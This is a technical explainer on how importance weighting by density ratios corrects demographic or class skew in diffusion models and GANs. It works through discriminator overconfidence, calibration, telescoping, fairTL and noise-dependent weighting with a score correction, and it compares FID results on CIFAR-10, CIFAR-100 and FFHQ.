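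In an experiment on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, Kim and colleagues used a dataset of 40,000 faces, 80% of them women, and a reference set of 5,000, split evenly between women and men. More than 75% of the images in the larger set received weights below 0.01. If the two sets differ only in their gender shares, the weights should be 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men, far above 0.01.

A weight that low means that the discriminator was at least 99% sure the image came from the skewed dataset, when the correct probability is 62% for a woman and 29% for a man. The more than 30,000 photographs with such low weights had less total weight than 400 photographs with a weight of 1. The mean weight should be 1, so the remaining quarter of the photographs would have to average about 4, which is more than even the men should get.

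The discriminator still tended to give men higher weights than women, but this difference was small compared with the effect of its confidence about where each picture came from. The diffusion model therefore learned mostly from the reference photographs and began to overfit them. On CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, fixed weighting produced many nearly identical images and a worse FID than no correction.

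GAN performance fell even further in the same test. Kim and colleagues report an FID of 260 for the weighted GAN, 284 for one trained only on the reference images, and 42 for one trained on all the data with equal weights. The good results on CelebA evidently depended on having plenty of reference data.

### Why the discriminator becomes overconfident

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the *density chasm*, a failure that Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) described in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio badly. Rhodes and colleagues measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log density ratio over samples from one of the distributions. In their experiments, the estimates typically broke down above about 20 nats, the unit of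 KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

They showed that limited data is enough to cause this. They drew 10,000 samples from each of two Gaussians, one extremely narrow and one broad. Their classifier has a single adjustable parameter and can represent the true ratio exactly, and a grid search finds the value that best fits the samples. The estimate is still far off, and neither the model nor the optimisation explains the error. The number of samples has to grow exponentially to reduce the error in equal steps.

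Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, give a simpler example that shows where the overconfidence comes from. Two Gaussians on a line have means m and −m, and both have variance 1. The log of their density ratio is 2mx, so a logistic classifier should find a slope of 2m. But if every sample from the right-hand Gaussian is positive and every sample from the left-hand one is negative, a steeper slope always gives a lower loss, so the best slope is infinite. With m = 3 and 100 samples from each Gaussian, the chance that no sample crosses zero is about three in four. When none does, training keeps increasing the estimate for as long as it runs, even though the true slope is 6.

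It is less clear that demographic skew creates a chasm in the original sense. If only the gender shares differ, the KL divergence between a 50/50 target and an 80/20 dataset is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats

This is about a hundredth of the level at which Rhodes and colleagues found problems. Even a 99/1 skew gives only 1.6 nats. The figure doesn't grow with image size, because the two distributions are the same within each group. Of the two causes that Kim and colleagues name, high dimensions and few reference images, the second is more convincing. The distributions are close together, but a large network can memorise the individual photographs in two finite datasets. Once it can separate them all, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain, just as it can on the line.

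The training schedule was long enough for the discriminator to memorise its training images. Kim and colleagues list 10,000 steps with 128 images per batch, half of them from the reference set. The discriminator therefore sees each reference photograph 128 times on average if there are 5,000 of them, and 1,280 times if there are 500. Worse, the images that need weights are the same skewed images it has learned to label 0, so the better it memorises them, the closer their weights get to zero.

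Choi and colleagues' theorem implies that the lowest possible average loss with an 80/20 skew is 0.642. If the loss on the training images falls far below that, the discriminator is either memorising them or using some difference other than the group shares.

### Repairing the weights

The easiest remedy is *calibration*. If a discriminator is calibrated, about 70% of the images it rates as 70% likely to be reference images are reference images. Choi and colleagues recommend checking this on images held out from training. If the check fails, they suggest *Platt scaling*, which passes the discriminator's raw score s through the curve 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b chosen to fit the held-out labels. Most of their discriminators didn't need this adjustment.

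They call calibration necessary but not sufficient. A discriminator that outputs 50% for every image is perfectly calibrated on balanced batches, but it gives every image a weight of 1, so the skew remains. Platt scaling can moderate extreme scores, but with a positive slope a, it never changes their order. If the discriminator ranks photographs by how well it has memorized them, the rescaled weights will keep that ranking.

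The images that need weights are the ones the discriminator trained on, and it is more certain about the skewed images among them than about held-out ones. A curve that fits the held-out images will therefore still leave those skewed training images with weights that are too small. A developer could split the skewed dataset into parts and weight each part with a discriminator trained on the others. This would prevent memorised skewed images from getting weights near zero, but each discriminator would still have only a few reference images to learn from.

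*Weight normalisation* divides the weights in each batch by their sum or mean. Choi and colleagues mention it as a way to limit the extra variance that weighting introduces within a batch. It corrects the overall scale but keeps the ratios between the weights. If one image in a batch has a weight of 5 and nine have a weight of 0.01, that image still has 98% of the total weight after normalisation.

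A developer can shrink the ratios by raising every weight to a power α between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and α = 0 gives equal weighting. This flattening makes collapsed weights less extreme, but it also makes correct weights less accurate. With an 80/20 skew and α = 0.5, the correct weights become 0.79 and 1.58, and the model learns a 67/33 split. When Kim and colleagues varied α for fixed weighting, they found an almost linear trade-off between FID and skew, so flattening mostly reduced one problem by worsening the other.

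### Weaker classifiers and better features

A weaker discriminator, such as a smaller network or one whose training stops early, has less capacity to memorise. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier when it reweighted the data for its image generator DALL·E 2. But a discriminator too weak to recognise individual photographs may also fail to detect demographic groups, especially rare ones.

Another approach is to give the discriminator features instead of pixels. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* trains a normalizing flow, which is a reversible network, on both datasets together to map all the images to a single Gaussian distribution. The mapping preserves the density ratio exactly because it stretches or squeezes space by the same factor for both densities, and that factor cancels when one density is divided by the other. In a two-dimensional example, a classifier using the mapped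 points estimated the ratio much more accurately than one using the raw points. The paper's image experiments used handwritten digits and characters, which are very different from photographs of faces.

A reversible map also keeps every detail of the image, including those that make it easy to memorise, so features that discard detail may suit demographic skew better. A discriminator given only such features estimates the average correct weight of all the skewed images that share them. This average equals the correct weight if that weight depends only on the group and the features are still enough to identify the group. If the only feature is the group itself, the method becomes weighting by group labels.

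Choosing the features is the hard part. Kim and colleagues built their discriminator by training only a shallow network on features from a pre-trained image network. It still collapsed, so the features must have contained enough detail to tell individual pictures apart.

### Telescoping ratios

The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose for the density chasm is to make the discriminator's task harder. They insert a chain of intermediate distributions p_1, p_2 and so on between the first distribution, p_0, and the last, p_m:

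p_0 / p_m = (p_0 / p_1) · (p_1 / p_2) · … · (p_{m−1} / p_m)

All the intermediate densities cancel, which is why they call the method *telescoping*. Each classifier only has to compare two neighbours in the chain. Since the neighbours resemble each other, the classifier cannot reach near-perfect accuracy and has to learn the actual ratio. To create the intermediate datasets, Rhodes and colleagues pair a random sample x_0 from the first distribution with a random sample x_m from the last and blend them:

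x_k = √(1 − a_k²) · x_0 + a_k · x_m

where a_k rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. The formula has the same form as the noising step of a diffusion model, with a second image in place of the noise. The classifiers share most of one network, and the product of their ratios gives the final estimate.

This method worked well for distributions more than 30 nats apart. Each classifier trains on its own blends, but all of them are then applied to the same unblended image, which could be a problem. Rhodes and colleagues did not find it to be one in their experiments, though they think it needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) builds on their work and proposes a classifier with more than two classes.

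Telescoping is designed to bridge distributions that are far apart, but demographically skewed data is already close to the reference data. It may still help, because 5,000 reference images and 40,000 skewed ones form 200 million possible pairs, and a discriminator cannot memorise that many blends. However, every blend uses one of the same 5,000 reference images, and at the clean end of the chain one classifier still has to compare the reference photographs with very slightly blended versions of them.

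### Transfer learning without weights

Teo and colleagues found the discriminator used to estimate density ratios "inaccurate and difficult to train", so their method, fairTL, does not use density ratios. It first trains a GAN on the full, skewed dataset so that the GAN learns to generate varied faces. It then continues training on the reference set alone, which moves the proportions towards the target.

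A GAN fine-tuned on a few images can forget the variety it learned and produce only a handful of different faces. To prevent this, an extended version, fairTL++, makes two changes to the fine-tuning. For the first few passes, it freezes the early layers of the discriminator, the network that scores how real images look, because those layers changed little when Teo and colleagues adapted the model with a large reference set. It also adds a second discriminator, a frozen copy of the first from before fine-tuning. The copy retains what the network had learned about realistic faces, while the version in training learns the new proportions. The copy's score makes up 40% of the generator's feedback.

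The table shows their results on CelebA with 90% women, as fairness discrepancy followed by FID:

| Reference set, relative to skewed dataset | Importance weighting | fairTL | fairTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.090 / 19.2 | 0.087 / 14.2 | 0.010 / 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.107 / 20.4 | 0.105 / 20.0 | 0.062 / 10.7 |
| 5% | 0.167 / 23.0 | 0.107 / 23.0 | 0.035 / 20.1 |
| 2.5% | 0.246 / 25.8 | 0.130 / 23.6 | 0.092 / 20.7 |

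Plain fine-tuning is fairer than weighting only with reference sets of 5% or less, where the weights are least reliable. At 2.5%, the discrepancy corresponds to a split of about 67/33 with weighting, 59/41 with fairTL and 57/43 with fairTL++. Small differences in the last column mean little because the reported uncertainty is as high as 0.034.

Fine-tuning also works when the original training data are not available, whereas importance weighting cannot be used because there are no skewed images to weight. Teo and colleagues took a public StyleGAN2 model, a GAN trained on FFHQ, and adapted it with reference sets of 2.5%. The discrepancy fell from 0.102 to 0.067 for gender, where the model was only mildly skewed, and from 0.376 to 0.025 for moustaches.

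All of these results are for GANs. Diffusion models also have trouble with small datasets. Kim and colleagues found that FID starts to worsen partway through training, and that the effect is more serious with fewer images. Fine-tuning a diffusion model on 500 reference images would carry the same risk, even though the model can already generate varied faces.

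## Density ratios that depend on the noise level

Fixed weighting computes its weights from clean images, where the discriminator can most easily recognise individual photographs. The diffusion model trains on noised images, which have lost much of the detail that makes this possible. Kim and colleagues therefore train the discriminator on noised images too, and use a separate density ratio at every noise level. They call this method TIW-DSM, where the T stands for "time-dependent" because they treat the noise level as a time.

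### Training the discriminator on noised images

Write p_data,t and p_bias,t for the target and skewed distributions after noising to level t. The density ratio at that level is

w_t(x_t) = p_data,t(x_t) / p_bias,t(x_t)

To estimate it, the discriminator receives the noise level along with the image. Its output d(x_t, t) is the probability that the noised image came from the reference set. Its loss is the same cross-entropy as before, added up over the noise levels:

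L(φ) = ∫ λ′(t) · { E_target[ −ln d(x_t, t) ] + E_skewed[ −ln(1 − d(x_t, t)) ] } dt

Here φ stands for the discriminator's parameters and λ′(t) for the weight on each noise level. In practice, the reference images stand in for the target. Half of each batch comes from each dataset, so Bayes' rule again gives the ratio without an extra constant:

w_t(x_t) = d(x_t, t) / [1 − d(x_t, t)]

The choice of λ′(t) affects how accurate a limited network becomes at each level, but not the ideal output.

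Kim and colleagues argue that noise should help because it brings the two distributions closer together and reduces the error from having only a finite sample of each. The second reason probably matters more for demographic skew, because the distributions were already close and the trouble came from memorised photographs. With noise, the discriminator is never given exactly the same image twice, and the fine detail that identifies a photograph disappears before broad features do.

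This protection is incomplete. A discriminator that had memorised a 64 × 64 colour photograph could combine the faint evidence from all 12,288 values in the image and match a noised copy to the original even when a person could barely see the picture. But in the face experiment where most of the clean weights had fallen below 0.01, the weights rose quickly with the noise level, and most were close to 1 at the highest level.

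Kim and colleagues measured the improvement on two-dimensional toy data, where they could calculate the true ratio. The discriminator was overconfident in both directions on clean points, and its error fell rapidly as the noise increased. The total squared error across all noise levels was 39.1% of the error from using the clean ratio throughout. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the true ratio approaches 1 as noise increases. Even a discriminator that had learned nothing about the groups and output 50% for every point would become more accurate at higher noise levels. The test therefore shows that the weights have smaller errors, but not how much information about the groups they retain.

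The noise levels resemble the chain of intermediate distributions that Rhodes and colleagues use in telescoping. Noise-dependent weighting avoids telescoping's mismatch between training and use because it applies each noise level's ratio only to images noised to that level.

### An average of clean weights

The ratio on noised images has a simple relationship to the ratio on clean ones. Noising treats both distributions alike, so the noised target density is an average over clean target images. Replacing p_data by w · p_bias and applying Bayes' rule gives

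p_data,t(x_t) = ∫ p(x_t | x_0) · p_data(x_0) dx_0

= ∫ p(x_t | x_0) · p_bias(x_0) · w(x_0) dx_0

= p_bias,t(x_t) · ∫ p_bias(x_0 | x_t) · w(x_0) dx_0

Dividing by p_bias,t(x_t) leaves

w_t(x_t) = E_skewed[ w(x_0) | x_t ]

The weight of a noised image is therefore the average clean weight of all the images that could have produced it, each counted by how likely it is under the skewed data. If the clean weights are 0.556 for group A and 5 for group B, then

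w_t(x_t) = 0.556 · P(A | x_t) + 5 · P(B | x_t)

For an image so noisy that nine in ten images like it came from A, this average is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

A noised weight always lies within the range of the clean ones, so in this example any estimate below 0.556 or above 5 must be wrong. Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same identity for models trained on rewards. They also show that the average weight over the noised skewed data is 1 at every noise level, and that the variance of the weights never increases as the noise grows. A developer can check the average at each level, which gives a more detailed warning than a single check on clean images.

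The identity suggests another way to estimate w_t. *Transfer Learning for Diffusion Models* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) first trains an ordinary discriminator on clean data to get w(x_0). It then trains a second network, which sees only the noised image, to predict that clean weight with the smallest squared error. The best prediction is the conditional average, so this network learns w_t, but it also learns any errors in the clean weights. If most of the clean weights are wrongly close to zero, their averages will be too small as well. Training the discriminator directly on noised images avoids this problem.

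Li and colleagues explain why calculating the average from the dataset, without a second network, fails in high dimensions. The clean image that produced x_t is usually so much more likely than the other available images that it receives almost all of the probability, so the calculated average is nearly equal to that image's own clean weight. To do better, a network has to generalise across similar noised images.

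### The two clouds in numbers

The effect of noise is easy to calculate for the toy data, whose majority cloud is centred at (−2, −2) and minority cloud at (2, 2). Both clouds have a variance of 1 in each direction.

In the noising formula, α_t is the share of the variance that still comes from the clean data. Noising multiplies both centres by √α_t, but the variance of each cloud remains α_t + (1 − α_t) = 1. The clouds keep their size and move towards each other. At a point x = (x1, x2), the density of the minority cloud divided by that of the majority cloud is

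r = exp( 4√α_t · (x1 + x2) )

and, for the 90/10 skew and 50/50 target, the weight is

w_t = (0.5 + 0.5r) / (0.9 + 0.1r)

At the centre of the minority cloud, both coordinates are 2√α_t, so r = exp(16α_t). At the centre of the majority cloud, r = exp(−16α_t). This gives:

| Signal share α_t | Weight at majority centre | Weight at minority centre | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 0.56 | 5.00 | 36% |
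| 0.1 | 0.65 | 2.13 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 95% |

In the middle row, the clouds overlap so much that only 36% of the skewed data at the minority centre come from the minority. The clean weights there average about 2.13 (0.64 × 0.556 + 0.36 × 5). In the last row, the cloud a point came from has little effect on its density ratio, so even a discriminator prone to overconfidence would have little basis for confident predictions.

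### Why the weight alone does not correct the skew

The obvious next step is to multiply the denoising loss by w_t(x_t) instead of w(x_0). This does not work. Consider everything the network sees at one particular noised image x_t. Many clean images could have produced it, and each gives a different target. Fixed weighting gives these clean images different weights, so it changes the average of their targets:

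E_skewed[ w(x_0) · ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) | x_t ] / E_skewed[ w(x_0) | x_t ] = ∇ log p_data,t(x_t)

Noise-dependent weights give all of these targets the same weight, because w_t depends only on x_t. Equal weights cancel when the average is normalized, so the best prediction is still the score of the skewed data.

In the 90/10 example, the noise-dependent weight for the indistinct image is 1 whichever group the image came from. The coefficients of the directions towards A and B therefore stay at 0.9 and 0.1, whereas fixed weighting would make them equal.

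The weight does affect a network that cannot fit every image equally well. The network will be more accurate where w_t is high, which is where the target distribution has relatively more images, but it still learns the wrong score there.

The same problem arises when there are no images. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model from a formula for an unnormalised density, such as one from physics. It also multiplies the loss by a density ratio at each noise level, but must estimate the target's score separately because the ratio only sets the weight of each noised point.

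### The score correction

The missing piece follows from taking the logarithm of the density ratio and then its gradient:

∇ log w_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_data,t(x_t) − ∇ log p_bias,t(x_t)

This is exactly the difference between the score the network should learn and the one it would learn from the skewed data. Kim and colleagues add it to the training target as a *score correction*. The full loss is

L(θ) = E[ λ(t) · w_t(x_t) · ‖ s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) − ∇ log w_t(x_t) ‖² ]

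where the average is over clean images from the skewed dataset, noise levels and draws of noise.

For the indistinct image, the correction subtracts 0.4 times the direction towards A and adds 0.4 times the direction towards B, so each direction ends up with a weight of 0.5.

In the two-cloud example, the correction has the same value in both coordinates:

4√α_t · [ r / (1 + r) − r / (9 + r) ]

The first fraction is the probability that the point belongs to the minority under the target, and the second is the same probability under the skewed data. At α_t = 0.1, the skewed score at the minority centre is −0.82 in each coordinate, a strong pull towards the majority. The correction is +0.60, which leaves the target's score of −0.21. The target's score isn't zero because the majority cloud is close enough to affect it.

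On clean data the correction is practically zero at both centres, because it is clear which group points there come from and the score hardly depends on the proportions. At the minority centre it reaches 0.60 when α_t is 0.1 and falls to 0.17 when α_t is 0.01. The correction is therefore largest at intermediate noise levels, where the groups overlap but are still distinguishable.

### The proof

Kim and colleagues prove that their loss equals ordinary score matching on the target distribution, up to a constant that does not depend on the network. The argument works at each noise level separately, so λ(t) and the average over t can be left out.

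1. Score matching on the target minimises the average of ‖s_θ − ∇ log p_data,t‖² over noised target images. By the importance-weighting identity, this equals the average of w_t · ‖s_θ − ∇ log p_data,t‖² over noised skewed images.
2. Expanding the square gives w_t · (‖s_θ‖² − 2 s_θ · ∇ log p_data,t), plus a term without s_θ that training can ignore.
3. The unknown score ∇ log p_data,t equals ∇ log p_bias,t + ∇ log w_t. The discriminator supplies ∇ log w_t, which leaves only the score of the skewed data unknown.
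4. A density times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the density. Therefore

 p_bias,t(x_t) · ∇ log p_bias,t(x_t) = ∫ p_bias(x_0) · p(x_t | x_0) · ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) dx_0

Because w_t and s_θ depend only on x_t, the known value ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) can now replace the unknown score inside the average.
5. Adding w_t · ‖∇ log p(x_t | x_0) + ∇ log w_t‖², which again does not contain s_θ, completes the square and gives the loss above.

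The fourth step uses the same trick that makes ordinary denoising training possible. Score matching on the target is minimized by the target's score, so the new loss is too, even though most of its training images come from the skewed dataset.

The correction has the same minimum without the weight. If every image counts equally, the best prediction at x_t is the average of the ordinary targets plus the correction, and this is

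∇ log p_bias,t(x_t) + ∇ log w_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_data,t(x_t)

With an ideal discriminator and an unlimited network, the possible combinations therefore lead to different scores:

| Weight in the loss | Score correction | Score the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Skewed |
| Fixed, w(x_0) | No | Target |
| Noise-dependent, w_t(x_t) | No | Skewed |
| None | Yes | Target |
| Noise-dependent, w_t(x_t) | Yes | Target |

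The correction removes the skew, although the method is named for the weight. The weight makes the network's errors count as much as they would on target data, which is useful but secondary. The ablation experiments by Kim and colleagues are consistent with this explanation.

They also point out that fixed and noise-dependent weighting have equivalent losses if the ratios are perfect, and conclude that any difference in performance comes only from more accurate ratios. That conclusion is a little too strong, because even perfect fixed weights vary more than noise-dependent ones, as the effective sample sizes of the two clouds show. This extra variation can make individual training steps noisier, so noise-dependent weighting could have an advantage in a finite training run even with perfect ratios.

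*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) also changes the training target, not just its weight, but it uses a pre-trained model's predictions together with a density ratio.

### Images missing from the skewed dataset

The clean ratio is infinite for images that the target contains and the skewed dataset lacks. Gaussian noise gives both distributions a positive density everywhere, so w_t is finite at every noise level above zero. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses the term "support chasm" for cases where two distributions barely overlap, and adds noise to widen the region they share.

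If the skewed data contain no points from the minority cloud, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.5r. At the minority centre, it is 4.4 million on clean data, but only 2.98 at α_t = 0.1 and 1.09 at α_t = 0.01. In theory, the score correction could still lead the model to the missing cloud.

This would be much harder for photographs, because all information about how the missing people look would have to come from the reference images, partly through the discriminator's gradient. A few hundred reference images might be enough to estimate how common a group is, but they contain only a small part of the variety within that group.

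### The two training algorithms

The discriminator comes first. Kim and colleagues repeat the following steps until it converges:

1. Draw half a batch from the reference set and half from the skewed dataset.
2. Draw a noise level for each image and add the corresponding noise.
3. Calculate the cross-entropy, weighted by noise level, and update the discriminator.

They then freeze the discriminator and train the diffusion model:

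1. Draw a clean image from the combined data, choose a noise level and add noise.
2. Run the discriminator on the noised image to get the weight.
3. Calculate the gradient of the log weight with respect to the noised image's pixels. This is the score correction.
4. Calculate the weighted squared error against the corrected target and update the diffusion model.

To include the reference images, they use the same even mixture of the two distributions as in fixed weighting. The weight is again twice the discriminator's output, 2d(x_t, t) = 2w_t / (1 + w_t), and the correction is ∇ log 2d = ∇ log d. This equals (1 − d) times the correction for the skewed data alone, and is smaller because the reference images have already moved the mixture partway towards the target. With 90/10 data and a 50/50 target, the mixture is 70/30. At the midpoint between the two clouds, d is one half, so the correction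 is half as large.

The formula is correct only if half of the images come from the reference set. This is easy to miss because the printed algorithm only samples from the observed data, without specifying the proportions. Suppose a developer combined 40,000 faces, 80% of them women, with 5,000 reference faces, half of them women, and sampled uniformly. Only one image in nine would come from the reference set, and the pool would be 77% women. Weights of 2d are meant for an equal mixture of the two sets, which would be 65% women. Even with a perfect discriminator, a little over 60% of the generated faces would still be women.

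The developer can either draw equal numbers from both datasets or change the weight. If a share ρ of the training images comes from the reference set, the correct weight is

w_t / (1 − ρ + ρ · w_t)

and the correction is the gradient of its logarithm. Equal sampling is simpler, but each reference image then appears eight times as often as each skewed one, which could encourage the model to memorise it.

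### Changing the strength

Kim and colleagues also apply the exponent α (unrelated to the α_t of the noising formula) to noise-dependent weights. Replacing w_t with w_t^α turns the score correction into α · ∇ log w_t. With the reference images included, the weight is 2w_t^α / (1 + w_t^α).

An α between 0 and 1 corresponds to different proportions at different noise levels. In the 90/10 example, α = 0.5 without reference images gives the indistinct image the same score as a 70/30 mixture. At low noise, where the groups no longer overlap, multiplying the skewed density by √w_t gives 75/25. Because the scores at different noise levels don't belong to the same clean distribution, the developer has to measure the resulting proportions.

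With a perfect ratio, α = 2 would turn the original 90/10 skew into 10/90. Setting α above 1 makes sense only if the discriminator underestimates the differences between the groups, or if the developer wants to overshoot the reference proportions.

### The discriminator's gradient

The correction uses the gradient of the discriminator, but the discriminator is trained only to output accurate probabilities, and a function with accurate values can have a very inaccurate gradient. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a log density ratio changes the ratio by at most about 1%, but changes the gradient of the log ratio by up to 10. By comparison, the true correction in the two-cloud example never exceeds 2 in either coordinate.

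Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, examine this problem for a method that adds a discriminator's gradient to the score when generating images. They prove that a discriminator with a low cross-entropy loss can still lead to a distribution arbitrarily far from the target. They also show that overfitting makes the gradient worse for one-dimensional data. When samples from the two distributions lie close together, the output of a discriminator that separates them perfectly has to rise and fall steeply between neighbouring samples.

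Demographically skewed data overlaps heavily with the target distribution, which avoids the density chasm but makes overfitting more harmful to the gradient. In the formula of Verine and colleagues, the gradient error grows with (1 − TV)⁴, where TV is the total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for completely separate ones). For 90/10 data and a 50/50 target, TV is 0.4 and the factor is 0.13. At a TV of 0.9, the factor is only 0.0001.

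Kim and colleagues use the gradient during training, which may be somewhat safer. The diffusion model has to fit the corrected targets with a smooth function, so it may average out some of the errors that vary most rapidly, but it would still learn any error that persists over a wider area.

Noise also helps here, because it makes the true log ratio smoother and the discriminator has to perform well on many noised versions of each image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio is still inaccurate at low noise levels. They tried switching to the ordinary loss below a chosen noise level, but this did not improve the results, although it seems sensible because the true correction for clearly distinct groups is close to zero there. As they raised the threshold, the results moved from those of the full method towards those of ordinary training. They suspect that the abrupt switch was at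 fault and suggest a gradual one.

Xie, Blanchet and Xu (2026), in *Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models*, address the gradient directly. They add a penalty to the discriminator's loss, proportional to the average squared gradient of the estimated log ratio f:

cross-entropy + λ · E[ ‖∇f(x)‖² ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages ripples that barely change the discriminator's probabilities but have steep slopes. The penalty made the estimated gradients more stable with small samples and improved the generated electrocardiogram signals. They also prove that the error goes to zero as the number of samples n increases, provided the penalty shrinks at the right rate and the densities are sufficiently smooth.

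The guarantee is weak for photographs. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the squared error shrinks as n^(−(s−1)/(d+2s−2)), where s measures the smoothness of the log ratio and d here is the number of dimensions. With d = 12,288 and s = 4, the highest value the theorem covers, doubling the number of samples reduces this term by less than 0.02%. The bound may be too pessimistic for demographic skew, because the true ratio may depend on far fewer features than there are pixels. The penalty could still help in practice, but if it is too strong, it flattens the true correction along with the ripples and leaves some of the skew.

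### Computing cost

The gradient makes each training step slower and uses more memory. On CIFAR-10, with four RTX 4090 graphics cards, Kim and colleagues report 0.26 seconds per batch for fixed weighting and 0.34 for noise-dependent weighting, an increase of about 31%. Memory use rises by 13%, from 13,258 to 15,031 MiB per card. Their fixed weighting also runs the discriminator at every step, but a developer could calculate the fixed weights once and store them, so the difference in practice may be somewhat larger. Noise-dependent weights have to be recalculated because each step adds new noise to the images.

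Training the discriminator adds little. It converges in around 10 minutes on one card, and the full 10,000 steps take about 30.

Generating images takes no extra computation, because the diffusion model has learned the correction and no longer needs the discriminator. Both methods take 7.5 minutes to generate 50,000 images. Ouyang and colleagues instead adapt a model trained normally on the skewed data by adding ∇ log w_t to its score at every sampling step. This avoids retraining and lets the user change the strength of the correction for each image. But the sampler must run the discriminator and calculate its gradient at every step, and in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, generating 50,000 images this way took 20.85 minutes.

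## What the experiments on noise-dependent weighting show

With perfect density ratios, fixed and noise-dependent weighting would teach a network the same score. Any difference in practice depends on how well they cope with estimated ratios and limited data. Kim and colleagues compared them on four public image collections:

| Collection | Skew | Skewed dataset | Reference set | Balanced pool for evaluation | Image width |
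|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes, long-tailed | 10,000 | 500 to 5,000 | 50,000 | 32 pixels |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, long-tailed | 10,000 | 500 to 5,000 | 50,000 | 32 pixels |
| FFHQ | 80% or 90% women | 40,000 | 500 or 5,000 | 50,000 | 64 pixels |
| CelebA | Gender and hair colour | 162,770 | 8,140 | 75,136 | 64 pixels |

"Long-tailed" means that a few classes have many images and the others have progressively fewer. The CIFAR classes, which are animals, vehicles and other objects, stand in for demographic groups. The researchers created the skew in FFHQ by selecting faces, but they kept CelebA's own skew. In all four cases, the target was equal shares.

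For each setting, they trained four diffusion models with the same network: one on the reference set alone, one on all the data without weights, one with fixed weights, and one with noise-dependent weights. Training did not use group labels.

Kim and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how skewed the unweighted model's training data were. They write its loss as an average over an equal mixture of skewed and target data. If they sampled images that way, the model for the 80% dataset trained on images of only 65% women, so the skew was already partly corrected. On CelebA they left the reference images out of the unweighted model's training data, which makes that comparison cleaner.

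### How they drew the reference sets

For each collection, Kim and colleagues built a balanced pool, nearly as large as the labels allowed, and drew the reference set from it at random, so the groups in the reference set are equal only on average. Choi and colleagues instead took equal numbers of women and men. A random draw is more realistic, and it makes little difference for CelebA, where the reference set has 8,140 images and each group's share has a standard error of half a percentage point. But on CIFAR-100, a reference set of 500 contains an average of five images per class, and about one class in eight has two or fewer.

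The balanced pool is also the set of real images used to calculate FID, so memorising those images improves a model's score somewhat. FFHQ has 70,000 photographs, so a skewed dataset of 40,000 and a pool of 50,000 must share at least 20,000. The scores therefore measure how well each model recovers a balanced version of a collection that overlaps with its training data, which is easier than matching new photographs.

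Kim and colleagues also measured FID regularly during training and kept the version of each model with the best FID, because models trained on few images start to overfit. This probably helped the reference-only and fixed-weight models most. But a developer would need a large balanced dataset to do the same, and could train on that dataset instead.

### Object classes and the size of the reference set

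The table shows FID for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the size of the reference set given relative to the skewed dataset. Lower is better.

| Collection and reference size | Reference only | All data, unweighted | Fixed weights | Noise-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16.47 | 12.99 | 15.79 | 11.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 11.56 | 10.75 | 11.45 | 8.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 10.77 | 8.45 | 8.19 | 5.59 |
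| CIFAR-10, 50% | 5.19 | 7.35 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 21.27 | 15.20 | 20.44 | 14.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 17.17 | 11.06 | 15.87 | 10.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 15.84 | 8.36 | 12.81 | 7.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 8.57 | 6.17 | 8.40 | 5.89 |

Noise-dependent weighting has the best score in every row. Fixed weighting mostly scores close to the reference-only model, as expected if the discriminator gives most skewed images a weight near zero. On CIFAR-100, fixed weighting is worse than no correction at every size.

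With 500 reference images on CIFAR-10, the researchers measured *recall* as well as FID. Recall is roughly the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover. It was 0.16 for the reference-only model, 0.18 with fixed weights, 0.40 with noise-dependent weights and 0.42 without weights. The unweighted model generated varied images, but two of the ten classes made up 40% of them. Noise-dependent weighting kept nearly all of this variety and improved the balance between classes.

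Larger reference sets help every method, partly because they add training data, so a fairer measure of the correction is its lead over the better of two simple alternatives, training on the reference set alone or on all the data without weights. On CIFAR-10, this lead is 1.48 with a 5% reference set, 2.67 with 10%, 2.86 with 25% and 1.13 with 50%. The method therefore seems most useful with a medium-sized reference set, since the density ratio is hard to estimate from a small one and a large one is nearly sufficient for training by itself.

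The improvement is large in most of the CIFAR-10 results but only between 0.28 and 1.04 on CIFAR-100, though Kim and colleagues call it large in every case. The tables give a single value for each setting, without the spread over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

### Faces with 80% or 90% women

The FFHQ experiments are closest to the 90/10 example used throughout. These are the FID scores:

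| Training method | 80% women, 500 reference images | 80%, 5,000 | 90%, 500 | 90%, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 12.69 | 6.22 | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| All data, unweighted | 7.29 | 4.88 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| Fixed weights | 11.30 | 5.50 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Noise-dependent weights | 7.10 | 4.49 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

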